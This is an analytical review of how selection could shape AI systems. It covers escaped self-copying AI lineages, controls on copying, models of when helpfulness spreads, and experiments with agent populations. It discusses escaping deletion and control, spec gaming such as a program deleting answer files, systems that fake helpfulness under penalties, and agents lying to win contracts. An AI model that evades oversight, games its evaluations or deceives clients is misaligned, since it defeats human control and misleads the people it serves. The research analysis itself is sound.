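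Even complete control over copying doesn't ensure that people get the trait they want. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by mutating candidate programs and copying those that pass the most tests. When researchers used it on a faulty sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, because the tests counted an empty list as sorted. In another experiment, one candidate deleted the files that contained the right answers, and the scoring program then gave perfect marks to that candidate and all its competitors.

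The researchers eventually got better programs by correcting the scoring or forbidding certain behaviour. That supports Boudry and Friederich, since people who control copying can fix a bad criterion and try again. But they first have to notice that something is wrong, which was easy in these experiments once somebody looked at the broken programs.

### What complete control would require

Müller and colleagues recommend that people keep central control over the reproduction of AI systems. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they believe this control must be absolute and complete. In the abstract of their article, which The Living Library reproduces, they also propose treating model versions as genetic material and changing selection pressures so that they no longer favour deception.

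They insist on complete control because partial control favours whatever evades it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose that AI systems have escaped and that each makes five copies of itself per generation. Defenders find and delete 99 per cent of ordinary copies, but only 90 per cent of the copies of a stealthier variant. Copies of the stealthier variant are ten times as likely to survive, so the variant's share of the population will rise rapidly.

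This arithmetic also shows that control doesn't have to be perfect. On average, each ordinary system leaves 0.05 surviving copies and each stealthy one leaves 0.5. Both lineages will die out, although the stealthy one will take longer. A lineage can grow only if defenders miss more than one copy in five. Similarly, people eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone. Boudry points out that such successes are rare, though, and smallpox is still the only human disease people have eradicated. Control needs a margin large enough to cope with variants that nobody has seen yet.

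Complete control would be very hard. Somebody would have to know where every copy of a model was and approve each new copy or modification. Developers could no longer publish weights freely, and companies that rent out computing power would have to refuse unapproved systems. Every government would have to enforce these rules, since systems could multiply in any country that did not. It is too late to control models whose weights are already public, because anyone who has downloaded one can copy it without telling anybody. Control could still cover more capable future models.

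Regulators would also need to know which systems to control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios will be difficult to use without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system of agents around a model as well as the model itself. This is sensible because a harmless model could become part of an evolving population if the software around it automatically copied and altered its prompts.

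Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, defend immediate action with the precautionary principle. They quote the Rio Declaration of 1992, which rejects scientific uncertainty as a reason for delaying "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that policy should address the worst outcome that experts consider possible. But under the wording they quote, a measure must also be cost-effective. Requiring approval before a system may copy itself onto new computers would be fairly cheap, because few legitimate products need to do this. A worldwide ban on publishing weights would cost much more, and the principle alone doesn't justify it.

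Central control could also make AI systems more alike. If one authority approved every model by the same criterion, it would remove the variety of breeders that Boudry regards as protection against convergence. A flaw that its tests missed could then spread through the whole population. The authority could reduce this risk by controlling who may copy systems while letting different organisations decide which traits they want.

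### How near open competition is

Open competition requires systems to copy themselves repeatedly. A system has to obtain its weights or other essential parts, find a computer that can run them, pay for or break into it, start the copy, and avoid deletion long enough to repeat the process. Its copies must also differ in ways that their own copies inherit.

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that success rates in controlled tests of the skills needed for self-copying had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. It judged that models were then unlikely to succeed in real conditions. More recently, Müller and colleagues cited one preprint as evidence that AI systems had copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and another, from 2026, as evidence that they had made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses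 in other computers. These results are evidence that AI systems can copy themselves, but they don't show that a population of such systems could sustain itself.

If a system completed each of the five steps needed to copy itself 60 per cent of the time, it would complete all five in only about 8 per cent of attempts. But if the attempts were independent and failures didn't alert anyone, a system that made 13 attempts before somebody deleted it would leave one copy on average. With 20 attempts it would leave about 1.6, so the population could grow. The time defenders take to respond can therefore matter as much as the system's skill.

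Exact copies of an AI system would spread without evolving. Boudry and Friederich make this point about most computer viruses, which reproduce at different rates but have no source of new variation. An AI agent could vary more easily, because it can change its prompt or notes and pass them to its copies. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and colleagues suggest that a language model could also work out what it needs to survive, then find suitable code and add it to itself. Bacteria do something similar when they acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from other lineages.

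The first feral AI systems would keep most of the traits their developers had trained into them, so they would not start as ruthless competitors. A reader who commented on Boudry's essay observed that feral dogs, similarly, still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they inherit traits that breeders selected. How long each trait lasted in AI systems would depend on how much it interfered with copying. A polite tone would interfere little, so it might last, but a habit of obeying requests to shut down would soon become rare.

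Simple digital simulations suggest what could evolve when humans don't control copying. In one called Tierra, programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites that exploited other programs evolved, followed by parasites of those parasites, without anyone designing them. But programs in Tierra had no human customers, and copying was the only way to succeed. Feral AI systems might have to earn money or obtain electricity from people, and Lo and Zhao argue that this dependence could favour helpful behaviour.

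Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral at some point, by accident or malice, and supports a ban on self-replicating agents. He expects the result to resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. He also observes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey.

The comparison with parasites is weaker than the one with viruses, because a parasite that destroys its hosts destroys its own food supply, while an AI system that competes with people for computing power or electricity might not depend on them in that way. Boudry acknowledges that human hunters exterminated several large animals in the late Pleistocene, but replies that feral AI systems would also face obedient ones working for people. Whether that is enough protection depends on who has more computing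 power. Developers and their customers now have nearly all of it, and an escaped system would have to buy, borrow or steal every computer it used.

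## When dependence on humans favours helpful behaviour

An AI system that needs people for its computers, electricity and repairs seems to have a reason to treat them well. Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would probably be kind to us because they depended on us. In a mathematical model that Lo and Zhao presented in November 2026, selection can favour some helpful behaviour if people are choosy about which systems they repair, but dependence alone does not help it spread.

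### Why dependence is not enough

Suppose two equally common lineages both rely on a prosperous human economy. Copies in lineage A use a tenth of their resources to keep hospitals and power stations running, while copies in lineage B use all of theirs to make more copies of themselves. A's work enlarges the economy, which lets both lineages grow by an extra 20 per cent per generation. But A still grows 0.9 times as fast as B, so after 22 generations it is about a tenth as common as B.

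Doubling the benefit to the economy wouldn't save A, because B would gain just as much. Lo and Zhao prove that selection favours no helpfulness at all if people support helpful and unhelpful copies equally. Helpfulness can spread only if people give helpful copies extra support.

### Helpfulness as insurance

Copies of one model share weights and often data centres, so a single fault, power cut or forced shutdown can stop them all at once. Somebody then has to restart them. Helping people slows a lineage's growth somewhat in normal times, but if people restart only the copies that helped them, it also reduces the lineage's losses in a failure.

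The following example simplifies the model and uses invented numbers. In 90 per cent of generations, nothing goes wrong. A self-directed copy, which spends nothing on people, then leaves three copies, and a helpful one leaves two. In the other 10 per cent, a shared failure stops every copy. People restart all the helpful copies and none of the self-directed ones, and each restarted copy leaves one copy. If f is the share of copies that help, the lineage multiplies by 3 − f in a normal generation and by f in one with a failure.

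| Share of copies that help | Growth in a normal generation | Growth in a failure | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | dies out |
| 10% | 2.9 | 0.1 | 2.07 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.17 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.09 |
| 100% | 2 | 1 | 1.87 |

The lineage that wins in the long run is the one whose growth has the highest geometric mean, which is also the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

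average log growth = 0.9 × log(3 − f) + 0.1 × log f

This is highest when f is 0.3, so selection favours lineages in which 30 per cent of copies help. A self-directed copy still leaves more copies on average than a helpful one (2.7 against 1.9), but a lineage made up only of self-directed copies dies out at the first failure.

The calculation comes from an older model of animal behaviour, described in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012). In the model, animals nest either in a valley, where their young thrive in sunshine and drown in rain, or on a plateau, where the reverse happens. It is sunny 75 per cent of the time. In the simulation, animals that always chose the valley increased from 10 to almost 16 million in 13 generations, then all died the first time it rained. Those that chose the valley three-quarters of the time numbered 174 million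 after 25 generations, more than any other type.

Mixed behaviour wins only because the risk is shared. If each copy in the AI example failed independently, about a tenth of a large self-directed lineage would fail in each generation. The lineage would still grow 2.7-fold per generation, so self-directed copies would take over.

The same reasoning applies to an agent's choice between finishing a task and obeying a rule. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) considers an environment that rewards finishing the task in 80 per cent of generations and obeying the rule in 20 per cent. In this theory, selection produces only as much good conduct as the environment rewards, so the fastest-growing lineage obeys the rule 20 per cent of the time. If a test environment rewards only finished tasks, selection favours agents that never obey, and these die out in the first generation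 after release in which people reward obedience.

### How accurate people have to be

People will sometimes restart self-directed copies by mistake. If they do so at a rate of 0.2, the lineage in the example multiplies by 0.2 + 0.8f in a failure, and the favoured share of helpful copies falls from 30 to 7.5 per cent. At a rate of 0.25 or above, the favoured share is zero, because enough self-directed copies are restarted that the benefit of having helpful copies in a failure no longer makes up for their slower growth the rest of the time.

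In Lo and Zhao's own version the mistakes run both ways. People with an accuracy of s restart a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The favoured share is then:

favoured share = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + a) ÷ (2s − 1)

Here p is the probability of a shared failure in any generation, c is the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping, and a is the lineage's ability to restart itself, as a fraction of what people can do for it. A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. ChatGPT and Claude supplied some of the paper's derivations, but this formula is easy to check by hand. With p = 0.1, c = 1/3, perfect accuracy and no ability to self-restart, it gives 30 per cent, as in the example.

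With failures in 2 per cent of generations and a cost of 10 per cent, the favoured share is at most 20 per cent, even if people never make a mistake. It is zero once a reaches about 0.20, however accurate people are. If the lineage can't restart itself, people must be more than about 86 per cent accurate for the share to be above zero, compared with 50 per cent for random choice. Making AI systems more reliable also reduces the favoured share, because protection against failures is worth less when failures are rarer.

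People can also reward helpful copies in normal times, with money, data or computing power. If the reward is a fraction B of a copy's normal output, selection favours complete helpfulness whenever:

(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

For example, if people are 90 per cent accurate and helping puts a system at a 10 per cent disadvantage, a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough to favour helping. Rewarding helpful systems seems more realistic than restarting after failures, since customers already pay for AI services. But they pay for what benefits them, or appears to, and may pay nothing for a system's good effects on others.

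### Copies that act together or plan ahead

The insurance works best if each copy in a lineage decides independently whether to help, with the same inherited probability of helping. But copies with the same weights may well act alike, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

Lo and Zhao also analyse the opposite extreme, in which all copies of a lineage make the same choice in each generation. The lineage then cannot spread its risk, so selection favours either complete helpfulness or none. In the worked example, it favours complete helpfulness only if people mistakenly restart fewer than about 2.6 per cent of self-directed copies. When copies chose independently, some helpfulness persisted at error rates of up to 25 per cent.

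A single fixed probability of helping also rules out planning. If a lineage could foresee failures, it would help only in the generations when one was coming. In the example, it would triple in every normal generation and stay the same size in a failure. Its long-run growth factor would be 2.69, compared with 2.17 for the best unplanned mixture, although it would help in only 10 per cent of generations. People could make this tactic less effective by judging copies on a long record instead of their latest behaviour. Lo and Zhao leave out such planning, and acknowledge that more capable systems might anticipate selection or influence the institutions that evaluate them.

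What people repair also matters. In the model, they restart individual copies according to how each behaved. That is possible if the copies run on separate machines, but a patch to faulty weights repairs every copy at once, so people can't withhold it from the self-directed ones. They could instead decide whether to repair the whole lineage. If, in the worked example, they repaired only lineages in which at least half the copies helped, the favoured share of helpful copies would be 50 per cent, because a lineage with a smaller share would die out and a larger share would only add to the disadvantage of helping.

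Judging whole lineages would therefore let people set the standard themselves, but they would have to be willing to leave a failed system switched off. A hospital whose scheduling system had stopped working would probably want it restarted whatever its record. The more people depend on a system, the harder it is for them to make restarting it conditional on its record.

### How a lineage can stop needing people

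The formula's a can rise because a lineage invests in its own recovery, for example by paying for backup computers. Lo and Zhao find that selection then favours either helping or investing in recovery, whichever brings back more copies for the same outlay, and not a mixture of the two. In one example, failures occur in 5 per cent of generations, helping costs 10 per cent and people are 95 per cent accurate. The favoured share of helpful copies is about 45 per cent as long as helping brings back more copies for the same outlay, but drops to zero once backups do.

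Dependence can also weaken without any new technology. If people can restart only a limited number of copies, growth in the AI population leaves less of this capacity for each copy. Suppose again that failures occur in 2 per cent of generations, helping costs 10 per cent, and people never make mistakes. If a starts at 0.05, the favoured share is 15 per cent. If the AI population doubles, a doubles too, and the share falls to 10 per cent. After another doubling, the share is below 1 per cent.

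The loss of helpfulness becomes permanent if the AI population can keep growing without human repairs. If it can't, failures will repeatedly shrink the population, and helpfulness may return when there is again enough repair capacity for the systems that remain. Population growth doesn't stretch repair capacity in this way when the repair is a software patch, because the same patch works for any number of copies.

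### Who does the checking

Finding out which systems have been helpful takes time and money, but everyone may benefit if the systems become more helpful as a result. Lo and Zhao therefore treat accurate targeting as a public good, something people can enjoy without contributing to it. They divide humans into those who check whether an AI system has been helpful before restarting it and those who restart systems at random. If both groups benefit equally, those who don't check do better because they spend less time and money. Checking then dies out, and selection no longer favours helpful AI.

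If checkers are always right and people need an overall accuracy of 86 per cent, about 71 per cent of people must check before selection favours any helpfulness. Below that level, a private advantage for checkers has no effect, because there is no helpful AI for them to gain from. Above it, checking can spread if the private gain outweighs the burden of checking, since more checking makes AI more helpful, which increases the gain. The same population can therefore end up with everyone checking or no one checking, depending on how many people check at the start and how fast AI's influence grows.

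In the model, checking is an inherited habit that spreads or disappears over human generations. Real people and companies can change their habits much faster, and they can pay for public goods through taxes. A regulator or an insurer that published reliable records of each system's behaviour would make checking much easier for everyone else. Lo and Zhao recognise that institutions could change the result but don't include them in the model.

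Free riding is also a smaller problem where an AI system helps only those who pay for it. A company that checks its accounting software benefits from the accurate accounts itself. The danger is greater for traits such as refusing to help with fraud, because most of the people those traits protect don't choose the system.

### Enough helpfulness for people to survive

Selection favours the share of helpful copies that is best for the AI lineage, which may be too low for people. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful copies increase human population growth and self-directed ones reduce it, by amounts that rise as AI becomes more common. If AI's influence can grow without limit, people need at least this share of copies to help:

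required share = harm ÷ (benefit + harm)

If a helpful copy does twice as much good as a self-directed copy does harm, at least one third of the copies must be helpful for the good to offset the harm. In one of the paper's simulations, the helpful share settles at 0.20, below the required one third.

Luck can also determine the outcome. In a pair of simulated runs, AI can recover from failures without people, and people's capacity to restart it grows with their numbers. The required share of helpful copies is 0.32. The runs begin identically, but one has five failures in the first human generation and the other has one. With five failures, AI spreads slowly at first, the human population grows, and the favoured share of helpful copies passes 0.32 in time. With one failure, AI becomes common too early, people decline, and their shrinking ability to restart systems removes the remaining incentive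 to help. The favoured share passed the required level within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 random sequences of failures.

In another run, AI can't restart itself at all, and the helpful share is only 0.20. People decline, but that leaves fewer of them to restart AI after failures, so the AI population collapses and people recover. An AI population that depends completely on human repairs can still do people great harm, but Lo and Zhao prove that, under their assumptions, it can't drive them to extinction.

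People in these runs cannot respond to their own decline, for example by shutting down harmful systems. The sizes of the benefit and harm are also assumed, not derived from an economic model. The simulations are therefore stronger evidence that partial helpfulness can be insufficient than that any particular level of helpfulness would be insufficient.

To see how often selection favours enough helpfulness, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of failure rate, cost, accuracy and required share. The favoured share exceeded the required one in only 2.4 per cent of these combinations, even though Lo and Zhao assumed that AI couldn't restart itself. They warn against reading this figure as a probability, since nobody knows the true ranges. More favourable ranges for all four quantities raised it to 99.7 per cent. With the original ranges, adding a reward of 20 per cent in normal times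 raised it from 2.4 to 36.4 per cent, more than a favourable range for any single quantity did. This supports relying more on regular rewards than on repairs after failures.

### Penalties that favour evasion

At present people can also restrict systems they judge to be self-directed, for instance by cutting their computing power. Lo and Zhao compare four types of system under such a penalty. One stays self-directed, one becomes helpful, one only looks helpful, and one escapes by copying itself to where people have no control. In their example, helping reduces growth by 10 per cent, looking helpful by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent. People misjudge a tenth of the self-directed systems and a tenth of the helpful ones. The table shows each type's growth as a fraction of what a self-directed system would achieve without a penalty.

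| Penalty | Self-directed | Genuinely helpful | Looks helpful | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Selection favours genuine helpfulness only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Remaining self-directed does better when the penalty is smaller, and when it is larger, the risk of wrongful punishment makes faking helpfulness a better strategy than honest helpfulness. Baker and colleagues saw similar concealment in training.

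In this example, the problem would disappear if people misjudged 5 per cent of systems instead of 10. Genuine helpfulness would then win under any penalty above about 11 per cent. The upper limit would also disappear if faking helpfulness took as much effort as escaping. Someone who can't improve the tests should therefore be wary of increasing the penalty.

People can impose penalties only if they can manage without the systems they penalise. In a separate calculation, Lo and Zhao assume that keeping the skills to work without AI reduces people's success but protects them when AI fails. Suppose the reduction is 30 per cent, the largest possible penalty is 50 per cent, and there are 50 AI generations to one human generation. If AI fails in 1 per cent of its generations, selection favours people who keep their skills, and the full penalty remains available. If it fails in 0.2 per cent, only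 about a third of people keep their skills and the penalty shrinks to 16 per cent, which is too weak to favour helpfulness if helping reduces an AI system's success by 20 per cent.

### What happens after control ends

People might use penalties to establish helpful AI and then lose control over copying, so that the systems become what Boudry and Friederich call feral. Lo and Zhao calculate that if people then restart copies at random, and helping reduces a lineage's copying rate by 5 per cent, the ratio of fully helpful to self-directed systems falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value in 50 AI generations.

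Erosion is much slower if people continue to favour helpful copies after failures. In three simulated cases in the paper, people apply a 30 per cent penalty and a 10 per cent reward for 40 AI generations, then stop both. Over the next 50 generations, the average helpful share is still at least 87 per cent in every case. In the long run it falls to 48, 38 or 20 per cent, depending on the case. The median time to come close to these levels ranges from 600 to 2,200 generations.

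At six months per generation, that would take 300 to 1,100 years. Developers would surely redesign their systems many times before then, so for base models the long-run share is a poor predictor of what will happen. For agents that a program copies every day, the same change would take roughly two to six years. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows that selection can be slower still if the favoured variant starts out rare.

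A long period of good behaviour after people give up control is weak evidence that the good behaviour will last, because the systems' average helpfulness would change too slowly to give much warning. The relative growth rates of more and less helpful variants would be a better sign, and people could measure them while nearly all the systems were still helpful.

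## Experiments with populations of AI agents under selection

Since 2024, several teams have made AI agents compete and let the successful ones pass on their instructions or strategies. Most of these experiments used simple games and small or older models, so their numerical results won't apply to commercial AI. But an experimenter can record every agent's ancestry, hold the rule for success constant and rerun the same population, none of which is possible in a real market.

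### Selection or rewriting?

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied whether agents would learn to be generous. Twelve agents running on the same language model each started with 10 units of a resource. In each of twelve rounds, the researchers paired the agents at random, and one agent in each pair decided how much to give the other, which received double that amount. The giver could see how much its partner had given in the previous round, how generous the receiver of that gift had been before that, and so on, up to three steps back. The six richest agents survived to the next game. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote modified versions for themselves and joined them. Each population went through ten generations, and the researchers ran five populations for each of three models.

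Giving makes the giver poorer, so selection for wealth favours stinginess unless agents withhold gifts from stingy partners. On average, populations running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous, those on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and those on OpenAI's GPT-4o became slightly less generous. One Claude agent in the first generation planned to open with a gift of 40 per cent of its resources. A Claude agent in the tenth generation opened with 62 per cent, but gave less to partners who had given less than 24 per cent.

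Even with Claude, generosity took hold only in the three populations whose first generation gave away 50 to 54 per cent on average, and not in the two that started at 44 and 47 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold, though five populations are too few to establish one. When they let agents spend some of their own resources to destroy a partner's, Claude's populations grew richer and Gemini's much poorer. Gemini's agents used this punishment in 14 per cent of encounters and Claude's in fewer than 0.1 per cent.

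Vallinder and Hughes point out that selection may not have caused these changes, because the model that wrote each new strategy could have been biased toward more or less generous strategies. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Selection also looked weak. In six generations of Claude's most successful run, survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out, and about five such generations would be expected by chance. In the best GPT-4o run, survivors were more generous in only two generations.

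Telling the two causes apart requires a control population in which a model rewrites strategies the same way but success makes no difference. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each of their populations had 20 agents, which all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

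Pilgrim and colleagues ran ten populations of agents in each of two markets and ten in a control without money. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers were free, but every token an agent wrote (a word or part of a word) cost 1 unit. In both markets, a program replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. In the control, the program removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random, with the same kind of rewording.

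| Rule | Accuracy in first and last round | Tokens per answer in first and last round | Founding lineages left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Control | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although wrong answers were not rewarded, because agents that write out their working use more tokens and also get more answers right. The correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. It was almost as high within the control (0.78), so it comes from the language model and not from selection. The fall in accuracy is a correlated response, an effect breeders know from plants and animals. The agents didn't know what the market rewarded, received no feedback and had no memory, yet by the end their prompts contained phrases such as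 "You are a silent calculator".

Accuracy in the control rose by 29 points, which suggests that rewording tended to make prompts more careful, although the rise varied too much between populations to be statistically reliable. If so, selection in the token market had to overcome this effect. In the accuracy market, rewording would have added to the effect of selection, and final accuracy was 27 points higher than in the control. That gap probably understates the effect of selection, because more than twice as many prompts were reworded in the control.

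The changes took very few generations. The accuracy market replaced about 19 agents in a typical run, fewer than the 20 it started with, and the token market replaced about 50. An agent in the accuracy market breaks even if 80 per cent of its answers are right, so by the end most agents were safe from replacement and selection had almost stopped. An agent in the token market has to write fewer than 100 tokens to break even, and the average was still 160 in the last round, so selection was still strong.

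Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew that accuracy and token use are correlated in it, so their result isn't evidence of how often selection for one trait damages another that people care about. They also used only one model, and they adjusted the rewording instruction and population size in a pilot. But the pressure they simulated is realistic, since nearly every company that runs AI agents pays for tokens and some rarely check the answers.

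### How the rules decide which agents spread

Agents that do well under one rule can disappear under another. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who betray each other get 1. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In most of the tournaments, the population consisted of 24 agents: two copies each of ten simple programs, a Google model and an OpenAI model. Every agent played every other. The researchers then set the number of copies of each type for the next phase:

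next number = current number × (score per move ÷ average score per move)²

They rounded the results, adjusted the total back to 24, and repeated this until they had played five phases.

Each match had a fixed probability of ending after each move. When that probability was 75 per cent, most matches lasted a single move, so an agent that betrayed its opponent rarely faced retaliation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated on only 2 per cent of moves and grew from 2 copies to 16. The other 8 places were filled by copies of a program that opens with a betrayal and then repeats its opponent's last move. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated on 96 per cent of moves and was extinct by the third phase.

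When the probability was 10 per cent, matches were long enough for opponents to retaliate. GPT-4o mini still cooperated on most moves. This habit had eliminated it in another tournament, but here it was a slight advantage, and GPT-4o mini grew from 2 copies to 3 while Gemini stayed at 2. A program that guesses its opponent's strategy did best, with 7 copies.

In one tournament with a 25 per cent chance of ending, the population didn't change at all in five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as a balance between cooperation and betrayal, but their rounding is a simpler explanation. A type with two copies gains a third only if the formula gives at least 2.5, which requires a score about 12 per cent above average. It loses one only if its score is about 13 per cent below average. Types can therefore differ noticeably in fitness for many phases without their numbers changing. The researchers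 also ran each tournament only once, so luck could have decided some of the smaller gains and losses.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner avoided rounding by calculating with population shares instead of whole agents. In their coin game, a player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but the opponent loses 2 if the coin is the opponent's colour. The plain payoff-maximisers took over in this game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Another model judged that the agents told to deceive attempted exploitation most often and were the only type that regularly wrote code meant to mislead, but they earned little more than their opponents.

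Under the replicator rule, a payoff advantage of 1 per cent leads to the same takeover as an advantage of 50 per cent, only more slowly. The projection could therefore predict the wrong winner if ten runs per pairing were too few to show which of two similar types earns more. Actually copying the agents would expose this weakness.

#### Group size

A game's outcome can also depend on how many agents play it together. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 people who use AI assistants. Each user had one of three models and gave it either a selfish or a collective attitude. The models had written thousands of strategies in advance as short programs, so the simulation could run for 2,000 generations without calling a language model again. In each generation, every user compared payoffs with a randomly chosen peer and sometimes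 adopted that peer's model and attitude.

Imitation depended only weakly on success. Users copied an equally successful peer half the time, and a peer with the largest possible payoff advantage 73 per cent of the time. With a tenth of that advantage, an attitude would take about 184 of the 2,000 generations to rise from 1 to 99 per cent.

The assistants played three games. In the public goods game, each player keeps a unit of money or contributes it to a pot, which is doubled and split equally among all players. In the collective risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half the players contribute. In the common resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows unless they take too much. Welfare in the table is the players' total payoff, scaled from 0 per cent (the worst possible total) to 100 per cent (the best). The figures are averages over 100 runs.

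| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, the selfish attitude won in all three games and welfare was low. Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to selection between groups. If half of all users have the collective attitude, one in 16 random groups of four consists entirely of such users and prospers, while a random group of 64 almost never consists entirely of them.

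Another likely reason in the public goods game is that contributors lose nearly twice as much in the larger group. A player who contributes one unit gets back half of it in a group of four, but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64. Multiplying contributions in the large groups by 32 instead of 2 would help separate the two explanations, because contributors would then lose the same amount in both group sizes.

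Even in the small groups, selection favoured the collective attitude only slightly. Random changes in the simulation were equally likely to produce either attitude, so without selection about half the users would be collective. The share of collective users exceeded half only in the common resource game, where it was 56 per cent. In that game 84 per cent of users ended up using Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and these users were divided almost equally between the two attitudes. Gemini's strategies preserved the stock in groups of four whichever attitude had prompted them, so selection there acted mainly on the choice of model.

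### Bidders that rewrote their own instructions

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evolving Deception* that competing agents drift towards deception when they can revise their own strategies. They wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a contract. Each agent has private information about its skills, costs and speed, and the client sees only what the bidders say.

In the example scenario, a client wants an online shop built within 14 days for at most $5,000. One developer charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges $6,500. Neither can honestly claim to meet both requirements. GPT-4o plays the client, with instructions to consider whether each developer explicitly promised to meet them. The client never finds out whether a promise was true, so lying carries no penalty. GPT-4o also plays an auditor, who sees the private facts and counts false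 claims.

From the start, the six models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of bids, in contests with a single bid each and instructions that didn't mention deception. In the evolutionary part, each agent took part in a bidding session, reflected on how it had gone and rewrote its own instructions once. The table gives the results when the instructions allowed deception.

| Model | Contests won, before and after | Sessions with a false claim | False claims per session |
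|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 12% → 56% | 94% → 98% | 3.88 → 3.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 24% | 92% → 94% | 3.17 → 3.74 |
| Kimi K2 | 0% → 30% | 94% → 96% | 3.88 → 3.92 |
| GPT-5 | 8% → 46% | 98% → 96% | 3.58 → 3.84 |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 42% | 90% → 90% | 3.42 → 3.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6% → 46% | 94% → 98% | 3.40 → 3.72 |

Ying and colleagues conclude that agents learned to win by refining their lies, but the number of lies doesn't explain which agents improved most. Qwen's win rate improved the most although it made slightly fewer false claims, while DeepSeek had the largest increase in false claims and the smallest improvement in win rate. The agents may have learned to choose more effective lies or simply to write better bids, but the researchers didn't measure which.

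A third measure, the share of turns that contain a false claim, did rise for every model, but some of its figures don't fit the paper's own formulas. Qwen's bids each had only one turn, so the share of turns with a false claim has to equal the share of sessions with one, yet the paper gives 70 per cent of turns and 94 per cent of sessions.

Part of the jump in win rates may come from a change in the contest. The "before" figures match those for the single-turn contests, in which either bidder won only about 10 per cent of the time, so the client must usually have chosen neither. In contests with several turns, one of the two bidders always won. If the agents faced multi-turn contests after rewriting their instructions, many would have won more often without improving. A fair comparison would test the old and new instructions in identical contests.

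#### Guidance to be honest

In a smaller test with ten scenarios and three models, the researchers told some agents to win by being the best option and not to lie, although their original instructions still allowed deception. Gemini then won every contest. Gemini and Kimi made false claims in only about 40 per cent of turns, but they made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after rewriting without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the increase as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires. But they define the figure as a count of false claims, and Kimi made almost as many, 5.5, when it was encouraged to deceive.

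So the agents guided to be honest weren't honest, and their results can't show how a truthful bidder would fare. The same problem affects the claim that deception transfers better to new tasks. Qwen won in all nine unfamiliar scenarios when guided to deceive and in 67 per cent when guided to be honest, but both versions may have relied on lies.

#### What this has to do with selection

Nobody copied or removed an agent in these contests, so all the change belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation, as it did when El and Zou trained models to win an audience. Ying and colleagues nevertheless call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which in game theory means that once nearly everyone uses it, a few users of any alternative do worse and die out. Testing that would require putting a few honest bidders among many deceptive ones, then copying bidders according to the contracts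 they won.

The experiment shows that leading models from 2025 lied readily when clients could not check their claims and the task gave them a reason to lie. If 94 per cent of bids already contain a lie, selecting the winners can hardly raise that figure, though it could still favour more effective lies.

### Designing a decisive test

| Study | What varied | What passed on | What decided success | Generations and runs | Result |
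|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Strategies for giving | Strategies, rewritten by new agents | Wealth after the game | 10 generations, 5 runs per model | More giving with Claude, less with GPT-4o |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Ten programs and two or three models | The whole agent, unchanged | Points per move | 5 phases, 7 tournaments | Betrayers won when matches were short |
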